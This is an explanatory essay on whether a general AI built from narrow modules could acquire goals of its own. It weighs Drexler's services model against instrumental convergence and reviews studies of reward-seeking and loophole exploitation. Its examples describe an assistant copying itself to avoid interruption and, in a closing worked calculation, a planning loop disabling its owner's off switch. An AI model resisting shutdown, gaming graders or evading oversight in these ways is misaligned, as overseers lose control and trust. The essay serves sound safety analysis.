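# Could a general AI built from useful narrow components develop dangerous goals of its own?

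## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

A general AI system is one competent at most of the tasks people do. Engineers could try to make one by end-to-end training, which means training a single system on the whole range of tasks, or by building separate parts and connecting them. A design that gets its broad ability from connected parts is called a compositional architecture. Some people expect it to be safer because its builders would know what every part is for.

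Imagine a company that sells five products. Its perception module lists the objects in camera images. Its predictor estimates the likely result of an action in a given situation. Its planner produces a sequence of steps towards a given goal. Its language module translates between ordinary sentences and the other products' formats. Its tool-runner carries out commands such as placing an order or sending an email. Shops count stock with the perception module, delivery firms find routes with the planner, and no customer has thought that either one wanted anything. The company now connects all five with a memory and some ordinary program code, and sells the result as an assistant that runs a warehouse. Could the assistant want anything? If the owner decided to switch it off, could any part of it work to prevent that?

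People who answer "no" argue that combining tools with known jobs produces a larger tool. Eric Drexler's AI-services model, from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* for the Future of Humanity Institute, similarly describes general AI as a pool of task-focused services. Those who answer "yes" argue that a system can plan, protect itself or pursue ends nobody chose even if none of its parts has goals.

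A module, or component, is a part of a system with a defined job and a defined interface, which is the fixed set of inputs and outputs through which it interacts with everything else. The planner's only inputs are a goal and a description of the situation, and its only output is a list of steps. In software, a compound AI system is an application that joins one or more AI models with memory, search, tools and program code, as the warehouse assistant does. A narrow system is competent at one kind of task, however well it performs that task, so a chess program that beats every human is still narrow. A well-defined interface doesn't make a module narrow, because a language model may take in and put out only text and still handle an enormous variety of tasks.

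### Neat and scruffy

In the argument for modular AI, a system like this is called neat, meaning that its builders assembled it cleanly from parts they understand. AI researchers used the word differently in the 1970s and 1980s, when they often sorted one another into neats and scruffies (Poirier 2025, *Neat Versus Scruffy*). According to the conference abstract *Pluralizing Logics*, neats tended to model knowledge in formal logic and aimed for soundness (the program derives only what follows logically) and completeness (it can derive everything that does). Scruffies wanted a program that worked, even if it was messy.

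In a 1996 newsgroup thread, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, Engelson, Hirst and colleagues traced the labels as far as a 1981 conference paper by the psychologist Robert Abelson, who credited a colleague, evidently Roger Schank of Yale. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, recalled the split as partly one between laboratories. Stanford favoured logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planners. At MIT, under Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the prevailing view was that clean general methods could not work and that a program needed a lot of domain-specific know-how. There were exceptions at both places.

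Minsky himself favoured a design much like the five-part assistant. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argued that no single way of representing knowledge would be enough, because rules that look general in a small domain need more exceptions as the domain widens. Researchers should therefore build large systems from different kinds of parts that make up for each other's weaknesses, as the brain does with its thousands of specialised subsystems. He thought every formally neat method would need some "scruffier" machinery beside it. The warehouse assistant is scruffy in this older sense, since no single formalism covers its camera software, planner and language model. It is neat only in that its parts have known jobs and clear interfaces. The change of meaning matters because a neat researcher in 1975 could hope to prove what a program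 would do, and a tidy diagram of the assistant's parts doesn't provide that proof.

Two of Sloman's observations also apply to the newer sense. Neural networks rest on neat mathematics, but their behaviour on hard problems is scruffy and difficult to understand, so a module can have a clean interface and an opaque inside. He also expected any working intelligent system to get scruffier over time. It has information about only part of a changing world and stores its conclusions for later use, so a mistaken conclusion leads to others that are hard to find and undo. A neat assistant with a memory might therefore become much scruffier within a year of delivery.

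### What it means for a system to have a goal

An agent is a system whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it chooses actions to bring about certain outcomes. There are other definitions, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, found none that is widely accepted. It instead uses a list of properties, including reaching a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, and acting as if pursuing an objective.

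The definition by prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He called them stances. Taking the physical stance means working from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is hopeless for a whole game but useful when the machine is unplugged. Taking the design stance means dividing the machine into functional parts, assuming that each part does its job, and working out what the whole will do. Taking the intentional stance means treating the machine as rational, ascribing some information and goals to it, and asking which move would best serve those goals.

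The case for modular AI in effect relies on the design stance, which here means predicting what the assembled system will do from knowledge of each module's job. Dennett's example shows how such predictions can fail even when no part malfunctions. He wrote that the best chess programs of 1971 had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent did better by asking what a good player would do. This intentional description worked where the design stance did not, although the programs had acquired no mysterious extra ingredient.

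A system should count as having a goal only if ascribing the goal lets us predict something that we could not otherwise have predicted in practice. Without this requirement, the test would be too easy to pass, since even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett (1981) discusses this example in *True Believers* and answers that ascribing the desire gains us nothing, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put. He also insists that whether an ascription helps us predict is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose which stance to take.

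The same essay contains a thought experiment that could also apply to modular AI. Dennett starts with a thermostat and adds parts: an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel for the boiler. Each addition leaves the device suited to fewer other uses and makes its internal states more definitely about heat and about that particular room. He finds "no magic moment" at which a mechanism turns into something with a real representation of the world. The example treats agency as a matter of degree, which added parts can increase. But the device keeps its original aim, a warm room, so the example leaves open whether added parts can also introduce a new aim.

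How far to trust such ascriptions is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to an AI system is at least good evidence that the agency is real. Others are more cautious about language models. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour what it believes about the food on the table. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs and drives are both uncertain, and many different pairings fit the same behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims, often uses the language of belief and desire where the findings do not support it. One of its examples is a study which found that models could tell, more often than chance, whether a transcript came from an evaluation,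 and called this "evaluation awareness".

It is also hard to decide where to draw the boundary of a modular system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses an existing definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to that goal. The paper then argues, with a thermostat as its example, that whether a system meets these conditions depends on the observer's frame of reference. In a modular system, a boundary around the planner alone encloses a procedure that returns lists of steps, while one that also includes the memory and the tool-runner encloses a system that acts on a warehouse and corrects itself when a delivery fails. The same problem arises for groups of AI systems that exchange messages.

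### Four things called "its own goals"

A self-willed goal is one that a system pursues persistently even though no designer or user gave it that goal or would endorse it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) counts the self-generation of goals as part of autonomy, but generating a goal is not enough to make it self-willed, since a good assistant routinely generates small goals that its owner welcomes. People who speak of an AI having goals of its own may mean any of the following.

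| What people mean | Example in the warehouse | Self-willed? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal: an end that a designer or user gave the system | Keep the shelves full at the lowest cost | No, even if the instruction was foolish |
| Instrumental goal: an end the system pursues because it helps with another end | Get a login for a supplier's website | Usually not |
| Unintended learned goal: an end that training instilled by accident | Raise the camera's stock count, whether or not the shelves are full | Yes, if it persists |
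| Organising drive: an end that all the system's other activity serves | Keep running and gain resources, whatever the current task | Yes, unless someone designed it in |

Instrumental goals are hard to classify. The owner would approve of the login, and the assistant has no use for it once the task is over. But suppose the assistant copies itself to another machine so that nobody can interrupt the restocking. Nobody asked it to do this, the owner would forbid it, and the reason for doing it lasts as long as the restocking does. Copying itself therefore meets the definition of a self-willed goal, even though it serves an assigned one.

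Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate ends help with almost any final end, so agents with very different purposes would pursue the same ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless system. In his main example, a chess robot that picks whichever actions lead to the most wins will act to stay plugged in, because it cannot win games unplugged. It will also gather money and computing power to win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that some ends raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These ends include staying in existence and keeping one's present goals unaltered. Omohundro said in *AGI-08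 Talk* (2009) that he did not care whether the system was made of neural nets, theorem provers or anything else, so his argument also covers modular systems. But it applies only to a system that acts on a lasting final goal and takes account of its own continued operation when it plans. For self-preservation, Bostrom specifies a goal that extends some way into the future. A route-finder that returns a list of turns and halts does not meet these conditions, and neither does an ordinary chess program, which searches only board positions and does not represent the possibility of being unplugged.

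Unintended learned goals come from training. Suppose the company trained its planner by rewarding plans that raised the camera's stock count. The planner might learn to aim at the count itself, and send the forklift to park boxes where the camera will see them twice. Researchers use the term mesa-optimisation when a training process, itself a search for whatever scores well, produces a system that runs its own search for ways to meet its own objective. The case that worries them most, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), is a learned objective that extends beyond the next round of training, because the system may then have reason to score well for the time being so that nobody modifies it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, and that developers typically make it so afterwards by training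 it to follow instructions and win human approval. A module can therefore have goals before it is combined with any others.

Most people picture an organising drive when they hear that a machine has a will. The word "drive" is misleading here because Omohundro also uses it for instrumental subgoals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that he means tendencies a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological tug. He notes that most adults file a tax return for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent can likewise hold on to its power supply for instrumental reasons, without an urge to survive that runs through everything it does.

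### Three claims in one thesis

The thesis that a general AI made of useful modules would be safe contains three claims: that combining the modules adds no new capabilities, that it adds no new goals, and that any goals it does add are harmless. One of these can be false while another is true, since a system could gain a new ability without a new goal, or gain a new goal that is harmless.

The five products were connected to run a warehouse, which none of them can do alone. Running a warehouse is in that sense an emergent property, one that a whole has and none of its parts has alone. Taken literally, the claim about capability would rule this out, since the warehouse assistant could do nothing that the five products could not do one at a time, and no builder would want that. The version worth testing is that joining the parts yields no ability that the builders could not have predicted from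 the parts and their connections. The abilities that matter most here are long-range planning, deception and getting round a restriction.

Testing the claim about goals requires a rule for what counts as new. A goal would count as new if it appears in the combined system but in none of the modules, and if it predicts the system's behavior better than a list of the modules does. The owner's instruction is not a new goal, and neither is a fault the planner acquired in its own training, though that fault may still harm the owner.

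Critics of instrumental convergence have concentrated on the claim about harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of an end does not show that agents will pursue it, still less to a catastrophic degree. It notes that most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that staying switched on may help an agent with one of its goals without helping with its goals taken together, as with a warehouse assistant that also has the goal of obeying its owner. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot say which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with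 a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so how much harm a new goal could do depends partly on what the joined system can do.

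## Why might a system of useful parts have no will of its own?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives an especially thorough defense of the claim that combining useful modules adds no new goals. He proposes replacing the usual picture of advanced AI as a single powerful mind with a picture of many services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Together, the services might do theoretical physics, design spacecraft and improve AI itself.

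A fixed set of services can do only a fixed set of jobs. To make the system general, Drexler proposes services that develop other services. Suppose the owner of the warehouse wants the assistant to handle returned goods, which none of its five modules can do. One service discusses the request with the owner, others design and train a returns module, and another looks for ways to make it fail. After testing, the company installs the module. No system has modified itself. The general ability belongs to the whole pool of services, and Drexler writes that it is "not itself a thing or an agent".

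### Argument 1: Services do not add up to one rational agent

In informal discussions of AI safety, people had often assumed that a group of highly capable rational systems would act as one agent. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". His argument has three premises:

1. The theorem that connects rationality with maximising a utility function is a very weak constraint, and systems with no designs on the world satisfy it.
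2. Even if each service maximises a utility function, the group need not maximise one.
3. A client can deal with each service separately, which is impossible with a single agent.

He concludes that a system of services need not behave like a single agent with plans for the world.

The theorem is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, from the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The agent has to meet four conditions. It can compare any two lotteries. It never ranks lotteries in a circle. If it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. And mixing the same third lottery into two options never reverses its preference between them. For any such agent there is a function u, giving each outcome a number called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery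 L with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that L leads to outcome oᵢ.

The theorem doesn't restrict what u is about. Drexler points out that a system that never does anything satisfies the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does any system that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. A translation module is a fixed function from one piece of text to another. However much knowledge and reasoning its developers put into the function, it only returns a translation. High intelligence and perfect rationality therefore don't imply that a system is maximising something in the world.

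This premise holds, but it only removes an argument for danger and doesn't provide one for safety. If a translator and a ruthless planner can both satisfy the theorem, we can't learn which we have from the fact that it does. We learn little from a violation either, since people choose inconsistently and still have goals. The examples also fit the warehouse assistant's modules better than the assistant as a whole. Drexler notes that, by default, computational systems don't act in an open world, accumulate changes over time or pursue outcomes beyond the task at hand. A route-finder does none of these things, but the assembled assistant orders goods, keeps a memory and has to keep the shelves full for months.

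The second premise depends on the fact that utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding ten to each, leaves its choices unchanged, so there is no natural scale on which to add them to another agent's. For example, when the assistant has to pick a supplier, its delivery module might give supplier A a utility of 1 and supplier B a utility of 0, while its cost module gives A 0 and B 0.6. The totals favour A. Multiplying the cost module's numbers by ten makes the totals favour B, although neither module would choose any differently than before. Voting doesn't solve the problem. If one module ranks three suppliers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent this circular preference. Drexler adds that a client may welcome disagreement among services, for instance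 when one proposes actions and another criticises them.

But a company that sells an assistant will resolve the disagreement by writing a rule for combining the modules' outputs, such as ranking plans by expected profit minus expected penalties. That rule gives the assistant something close to a utility function. Even an assigned goal, if it lasts, can give rise to the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described, as long as the assistant considers its own continued operation when it plans.

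The third premise concerns a client's ability to question either of two competing services and compare their answers. Treating the pair as one agent assumes the client can't do this, so Drexler regards the two models as structurally different. How much the difference matters depends on whether clients make such comparisons. Drexler expects a mature pool of services to include one that coordinates the rest behind a seamless interface, and a client who sees only that interface is in practice dealing with a single system.

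The services might also collude and so act as one. Drexler thinks builders can readily prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and deal with one another repeatedly, and hardest among many different ones that keep no memory of earlier cases and see only the information their task requires. But he had expected specialised systems to provide the specialised services. Four years later, in his review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he observed that large language models, a single general technology, were translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. Developers can still, as he notes, make copies of a model differ through training and prompting, but they now have to do so on purpose.

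All three premises reflect an objection to anthropomorphism. The rational agent of economic theory began as an idealised human decision-maker, so an AI researcher who starts from it has already assumed that something plays the role of a mind. Drexler holds that mind-like systems occupy only a small region in the space of possible intelligent systems. He accepts, however, that persuasive arguments exist for regarding mind-like superintelligence as an attractor, a state that development tends towards from many different starting points. For him, the crucial question is how many starting points lead there. Argument 1 shows that some designs would not develop towards that state, but we cannot learn from the theory of rational choice whether developers are working on those designs.

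### Argument 2: Developers select for usefulness, not survival

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, turned to the way developers produce AI systems. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. We expect any intelligence to protect itself and strain against limits, he argues, because every intelligence we have met came from biological evolution. His reasoning runs as follows:

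1. What a selection process rewards determines what persists.
2. Evolution rewarded organisms that survived and reproduced, so self-preservation was a precondition for every other ability.
3. AI developers keep whatever performs tasks well, and their training objectives don't include the system's own persistence.

Therefore AI systems don't by default acquire a drive to survive around which everything else is organised.

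Developers usually select things smaller than a whole AI system. They adjust parameters, the numbers inside a neural network, to reduce errors on training tasks, and they choose network designs, data and training procedures by their results. They can learn how to improve a half-trained network from its poor performance, whereas an organism that fails leaves nothing to the next generation. An AI system can also stop for a week without losing anything. *The Resource Frame* compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for docility or milk rather than fitness in the wild. It also describes fleets of AI systems that pool their experience and receive the same updates. Knowledge carries over from one version to the next without any individual system having to survive.

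Drexler calls the resulting behaviour responsive agency, meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody prompts it or gives it a role. He distinguishes foundational agency, in which survival-directed goals organise everything else as they do in an animal, from contingent agency, which arises from particular conditions. *The Resource Frame* lists conditions including reinforcement learning (training that has a model try things and strengthens whatever scores well), designs that maintain a goal over time, and profit-seeking by companies. It also lists mimicry, because language models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce that behaviour when the context prompts it. The distinction matters because developers can remove a contingent risk by changing the condition that produces it.

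If the argument works, an organising drive is unlikely by default. The argument doesn't cover unintended learned goals or instrumental goals, which both count as contingent, but contingent risks can still be common. Language models routinely learn from human text, and reinforcement learning is now a standard part of their training. The warehouse assistant would also have a memory and a continuing job, so its builders would have supplied most of the listed conditions just by making a good product.

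*The Resource Frame* accepts the instrumental convergence thesis but stresses that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that merely reason about them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that even a rational agent with a final goal has no instrumental duty to keep it, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. That may be right about rationality, but it is less useful for predicting what a system will do, because a planner that ranks possible futures by how many boxes they contain will give a low rank to futures in which it has stopped caring about boxes.

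#### Selecting for a score

Developers can select only for what they measure. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another AI. If some tests contain mistakes, a model that only tries to write correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests and tries to get a high rating.

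According to Mallen and Shlegeris, at least three kinds of motivation could produce the highest score. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at something close to it, such as keeping its influence once training ends. A schemer has some long-term aim and scores well to have influence later. The third is a patchwork of narrow motives and habits that happen to add up to a high score. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Developers who select by behaviour alone therefore can't tell the three apart.

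The model qualifies Drexler's third premise. Training objectives don't mention the system's persistence, as he says, but a pattern of reasoning that aims to survive training may survive because that aim leads to high scores. Whether this happens often is uncertain. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models stay close to what they learned from human text and never discover many of the available tricks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to doubt that schemers in particular would last. The reasoning that connects a high score to a distant aim makes no difference during training, so it may fade and leave an ordinary fitness-seeker.

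Researchers have begun to test for such motives. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the ordinary way. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was the difference between the copies:

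grader gap = rate(compact style, when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it) − rate(compact style, when the grader opposes it and the other authority favours it)

A model that ignored everyone's preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap tended to grow from early to late training. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other and left out the grader. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a far larger effect on whether the model kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit faulty grading.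 That model had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

This result challenges Drexler's claim, in his four-year review, that language models don't seek easier text to increase their rewards and that reward is only a mechanism for updating parameters. The later versions of o3 did adjust their work to what they believed would earn reward. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four kinds of training environment with deliberate loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without any instruction to do so.

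Variety in training may explain some of these differences. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it was very rare at the start. This is probably because working out what the grader wants helps in every environment, while a specific trick helps in only one. If the toy model is right, a module trained on a single task is less likely to become a reward-seeker than one trained on thousands, which favours narrow parts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may make the question easier to settle, because it introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

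A reward-seeker need not care about staying alive, so these findings are compatible with a system having no foundational drive. They also fit the danger that *The Resource Frame* takes most seriously, which is AI that has become extremely good at pleasing people and harms them in the process, as feeds that maximise engagement already do. But the findings undermine the inference that if developers select for usefulness, the system will aim only to be useful.

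Selection also acts on whole products in the market. Drexler acknowledges in his 2019 report that software is most likely to stay in use if it is valuable and doesn't disrupt its own operation, and that an economy full of AI services would drift towards more resources and greater intelligence. He calls such drifts tropisms, after the way plants turn towards light. He thinks seeing a will behind them is as misleading as attributing one to the world economy, which also accumulates resources without planning to. In his later review he is more cautious about the process, writing that Darwinian pressures encourage agent-like tendencies over evolutionary time and that AI can evolve fast.

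### Argument 3: A mixture of narrow parts has no single goal

Another defence of the thesis comes from engineering practice. *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes the view, familiar from Omohundro's chess robot, that an AI would resist being switched off. Its argument has the following steps:

1. Training defines the world that an AI can think about. A part with a narrow training world cannot represent its own off switch.
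2. Engineers can insert ordinary code, or another AI, at any point in a system, and can train the parts separately.
3. A mixture of such parts is poorly described as having one goal, even if some of the parts have goals.

So whatever goals the parts have will be too narrow to become instrumental goals of the whole.

The post illustrates the first step with a program that plays Go. With a thousand times more data and computing power, the program would play far better, but it still wouldn't resist being switched off, because it has only ever considered positions on a board. The post also argues that narrowness is efficient, because an AI that runs a company gains nothing from thinking about the atoms in the office chairs or how to disable its off switch. As empirical evidence, it says that no existing AI had resisted being turned off, including Go programs, language models and automated trading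 systems.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theory of instrumental goals doesn't apply to a Go program, just as it doesn't apply to an ordinary chess program. The first step is also untrue of language models, an important class of modern parts, which are trained on text about off switches, power supplies and their own kind of training. The o3 experiment relied on the model's capacity to form beliefs about graders and act on them. A narrow part can also get information from a broad one. The warehouse planner may have been trained without any data about off switches, but the language module sends it a description of the situation, which might include the owner's plan to shut the system down at six.

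A stronger version of the first step doesn't require the system to be ignorant. Drexler starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant machine may have terrible aims, but it also implies that one may have a very small aim, such as translating one sentence. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and handles multilingual puns with ease, but is still a translation app. Even if it knew everything about off switches, gaining resources or protecting itself would only waste time, because its job ends with the sentence.

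A narrow job also needs limits on the time and resources it can use. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, from about 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead to a plan to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. That goal has a narrow subject but no upper limit. Finding the best move in ten seconds on the present computer limits both time and resources. Drexler thinks that practical work, including monitoring and upgrading other services, can nearly always be limited in this way. The goal "Keep the shelves full at the lowest cost" has no such limits as stated. A builder would have to choose to add them, for example by dividing the work into daily orders, each with a budget.

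The third step fails for many mixtures. In the post's comments, a reader objected that training might produce a network with a goal of its own. The reply described a robot whose controlling network needs a second network to approve each action. On this view, the controller may have a goal, but the combined system does not. Yet if the second network can only reject actions, the controller chose every action the robot takes. We could predict the robot's behaviour quite well by assuming it has the controller's goal, with some exceptions for forbidden moves, so by the test of prediction the combined system has that goal.

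The same weakness is easier to see in the warehouse assistant. Four of its five modules, including translators and predictors, have no aims that could compete with the planner's, and they do whatever the planner's steps require. Mixing different kinds of parts prevents a single goal from governing the system only if several parts have competing aims and none of them controls the rest.

### Does one safe design settle the question?

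Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that his opponents have much more to prove than he does. Anyone who thinks that capable AI is dangerous by nature, he says, must defend the claim that every sufficiently capable AI develops dangerous autonomy. To refute that claim, he needs only one design, and a way of developing it, that keeps a capable system within bounds and lets people steer it.

Some writers come close to making the universal claim. *Computers Don't Want* (2025) discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies few if any exceptions. But the argument for danger doesn't need to be universal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review a version on which advanced AI systems are likely, under certain assumptions, to seek power in dangerous ways. One safe design doesn't refute a claim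 about what is likely.

A simple formula separates the two questions. For the next advanced system that someone builds,

P(harm) = Σ P(developers choose design d) × P(harm | design d)

with the sum taken over all possible designs. An existence claim says that P(harm | design d) is low for at least one design. It leaves open how probable it is that developers choose that design, which depends on cost, competition and the appeal of a more independent machine. With many developers the problem is worse, because one bad choice may be enough.

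In his 2019 report, Drexler says that general AI agents will probably be built unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many people want to build them. In his four-year review, he says that language models may have made such agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people seem likely to develop them even though AI services reduce their value. As Alexander explains in *Book Review*, Drexler hopes that highly capable services will already be available to detect rogue agents and plan against them. That hope depends on the services arriving first and being good enough at defence, and showing that safe designs are possible doesn't establish either claim.

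The claim that some capable systems can be safe still matters because, if true, it gives builders and governments something to aim for. If every capable system became dangerous, the only safe policy would be not to build one. But today's narrow services don't establish that any very capable system would be safe. *The Resource Frame* asserts that responsive agency remains workable at every level of ability, but its evidence is how developers train present systems and how human organisations divide up large projects.

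### A claim about defaults

In the 2019 report, Drexler writes that because services can in principle be fully general, people could combine them to produce any complex agent behaviour, up to that of a single general agent. He also calls the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour a real concern, because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He expects bad interactions among services to be routine, and hopes that researchers will learn from many small failures before they face a large one.

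Drexler's report devotes a chapter to risks. Advanced services could help people build dangerous agents or do deliberate harm, and could provide entertainment that people welcome but that ruins their lives. The chapter ends with the possibility that connected services develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler sees no sharp line between agents and non-agents, so he calls for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on what agent-like behaviour would look like if it appeared in them. Elsewhere he imagines a reinforcement-learning system that has internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

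Language models made him more worried about one part of the case. In the four-year review, he says that his abstract point about utility functions still holds but that the news is "far from reassuring", because a model that can play many human characters could readily try to act out the worst kind of agent, whatever rational choice theory implies. He adds that a model playing the role of a system with certain goals becomes such a system. A prompt alone can therefore bring an agent into a larger system that uses such a model as a module.

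Given these concessions, the careful version of the thesis is about what happens by default. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reads Drexler the same way, as arguing that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction. He expects a system not to have goals of its own when people combine useful parts for ordinary purposes and nobody sets out to make an autonomous agent. He also expects combined services to achieve more than any one of them could, and he plainly rejects the claim that the results are harmless.

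The expectation that a system of useful parts will have no will of its own is only about what people get when they build in the usual way, so a counterexample that somebody built on purpose doesn't refute it. Serious doubt would arise if ordinary systems of useful parts repeatedly showed persistent aims that nobody had requested. The expectation would also become much less useful if builders began routinely giving their systems long-running objectives, lasting memory and wide permissions.

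## Can parts that do not plan form a whole that does?

The warehouse assistant contains a planning module, so it would be no surprise if the assistant planned. A harder case for the modular view is a system that plans even though none of its modules do. Builders can make one from three parts and a short piece of code.

The generator produces candidate plans. It can simply list sequences of permitted commands in random order. The predictor takes a plan and a description of the situation, and returns the probability of each possible outcome. The scorer takes an outcome and returns a number, such as the count of parcels delivered. Each part is useful on its own. A games studio might buy the generator to test its levels, and a delivery firm might use the scorer to work out bonuses. None of them chooses anything. The generator doesn't rank its plans, the predictor reports outcomes whether they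 are good or bad, and the scorer contains no information about how to bring an outcome about.

The code joins the parts in a loop. It collects plans from the generator, runs each one through the predictor and the scorer, and passes the best to the tool-runner, which carries it out. Then it reads the new situation and begins again. Its rule is to choose the plan p with the highest expected score under the predictor, which means the plan that maximises

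E(S | p) = P(o₁ | p)S(o₁) + P(o₂ | p)S(o₂) + … + P(oₙ | p)S(oₙ)

Here P(oᵢ | p) is the predictor's probability that plan p leads to outcome oᵢ, and S(oᵢ) is the score of that outcome. The formula has the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that one piece of software supplies the probabilities and another supplies the utilities. AI programs have long used loops of this kind, and the Go program AlphaGo ran a sophisticated one.

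The loop is an agent even though its parts are not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent when it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. Suppose that a bridge on the delivery route closes and somebody updates the predictor's map. The generator still lists the same plans, and the scorer still gives each outcome the same score. The predictor's forecasts change, but they would change in the same way regardless of what anyone wanted delivered. The loop sends the van by another road, which we can predict by assuming that the loop is trying to deliver parcels.

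A defender of the modular view could fairly reply that the loop is itself a module whose job is planning. But the loop's code only sorts a list and passes on the top item. It contains no goal and no knowledge of parcels, so an engineer who inspected the modules one at a time would find little in it to worry about.

### Ten parcels and a switch

Suppose the system has ten parcels to deliver, and there is a 20% chance that the owner will switch it off after five. The score is the number of parcels delivered. Plan A ignores the switch and delivers until somebody stops the van:

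Score of A = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9

Plan B first disables the switch, which takes as much time as delivering half a parcel, and then delivers the rest without interruption:

Score of B = 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

The loop selects B because a system that is switched off delivers nothing, even though neither the modules nor the scoring rule assigns any value to staying on.

Small changes reverse the result. B beats A whenever

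q × L > c + k

where q is the probability of a shutdown, L is the number of parcels that a shutdown would leave undelivered, c is the cost of interfering, and k is any penalty that the scorer subtracts for interference. At first, q × L is 1 and c is 0.5, with no penalty.

| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parcels, 20% risk of shutdown | 9 | 9.5 | B |
| The scorer subtracts one parcel for interfering | 9 | 8.5 | A |
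| The risk of shutdown is 5% | 9.75 | 9.5 | A |
| The generator never proposes B | 9 | – | A |
| The predictor does not represent the switch | 10 | 9.5 | A |
| A hundred parcels, 5% risk, one-parcel penalty | 95.25 | 98.5 | B |

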